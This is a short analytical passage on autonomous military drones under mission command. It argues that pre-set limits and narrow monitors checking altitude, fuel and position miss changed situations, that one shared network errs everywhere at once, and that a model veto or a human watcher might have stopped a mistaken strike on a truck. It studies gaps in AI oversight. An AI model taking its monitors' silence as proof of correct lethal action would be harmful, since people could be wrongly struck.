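The argument against relying on limits is that they are orders written in advance, and mission command exists because such orders stop fitting the situation. Adding more limits makes the orders more detailed but doesn't help the drone notice when they no longer apply. A fleet of drones running one network could also make the same mistake everywhere, whereas different lieutenants make different mistakes. A commander who sees no alarms may take that as a sign that the strikes are going well, even though the monitor only checked things like altitude, fuel and position.

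The case against seems stronger when a target can change between the order and the strike, as it can in most fighting on land. In the example, a shorter time window would have made the mistake less likely, and a foundation model's veto might have prevented it if the soldiers were still loading when the drone arrived. If they had already closed the canvas, probably only someone who had watched the truck since 14:00 and could still contact the drone would have prevented the strike.
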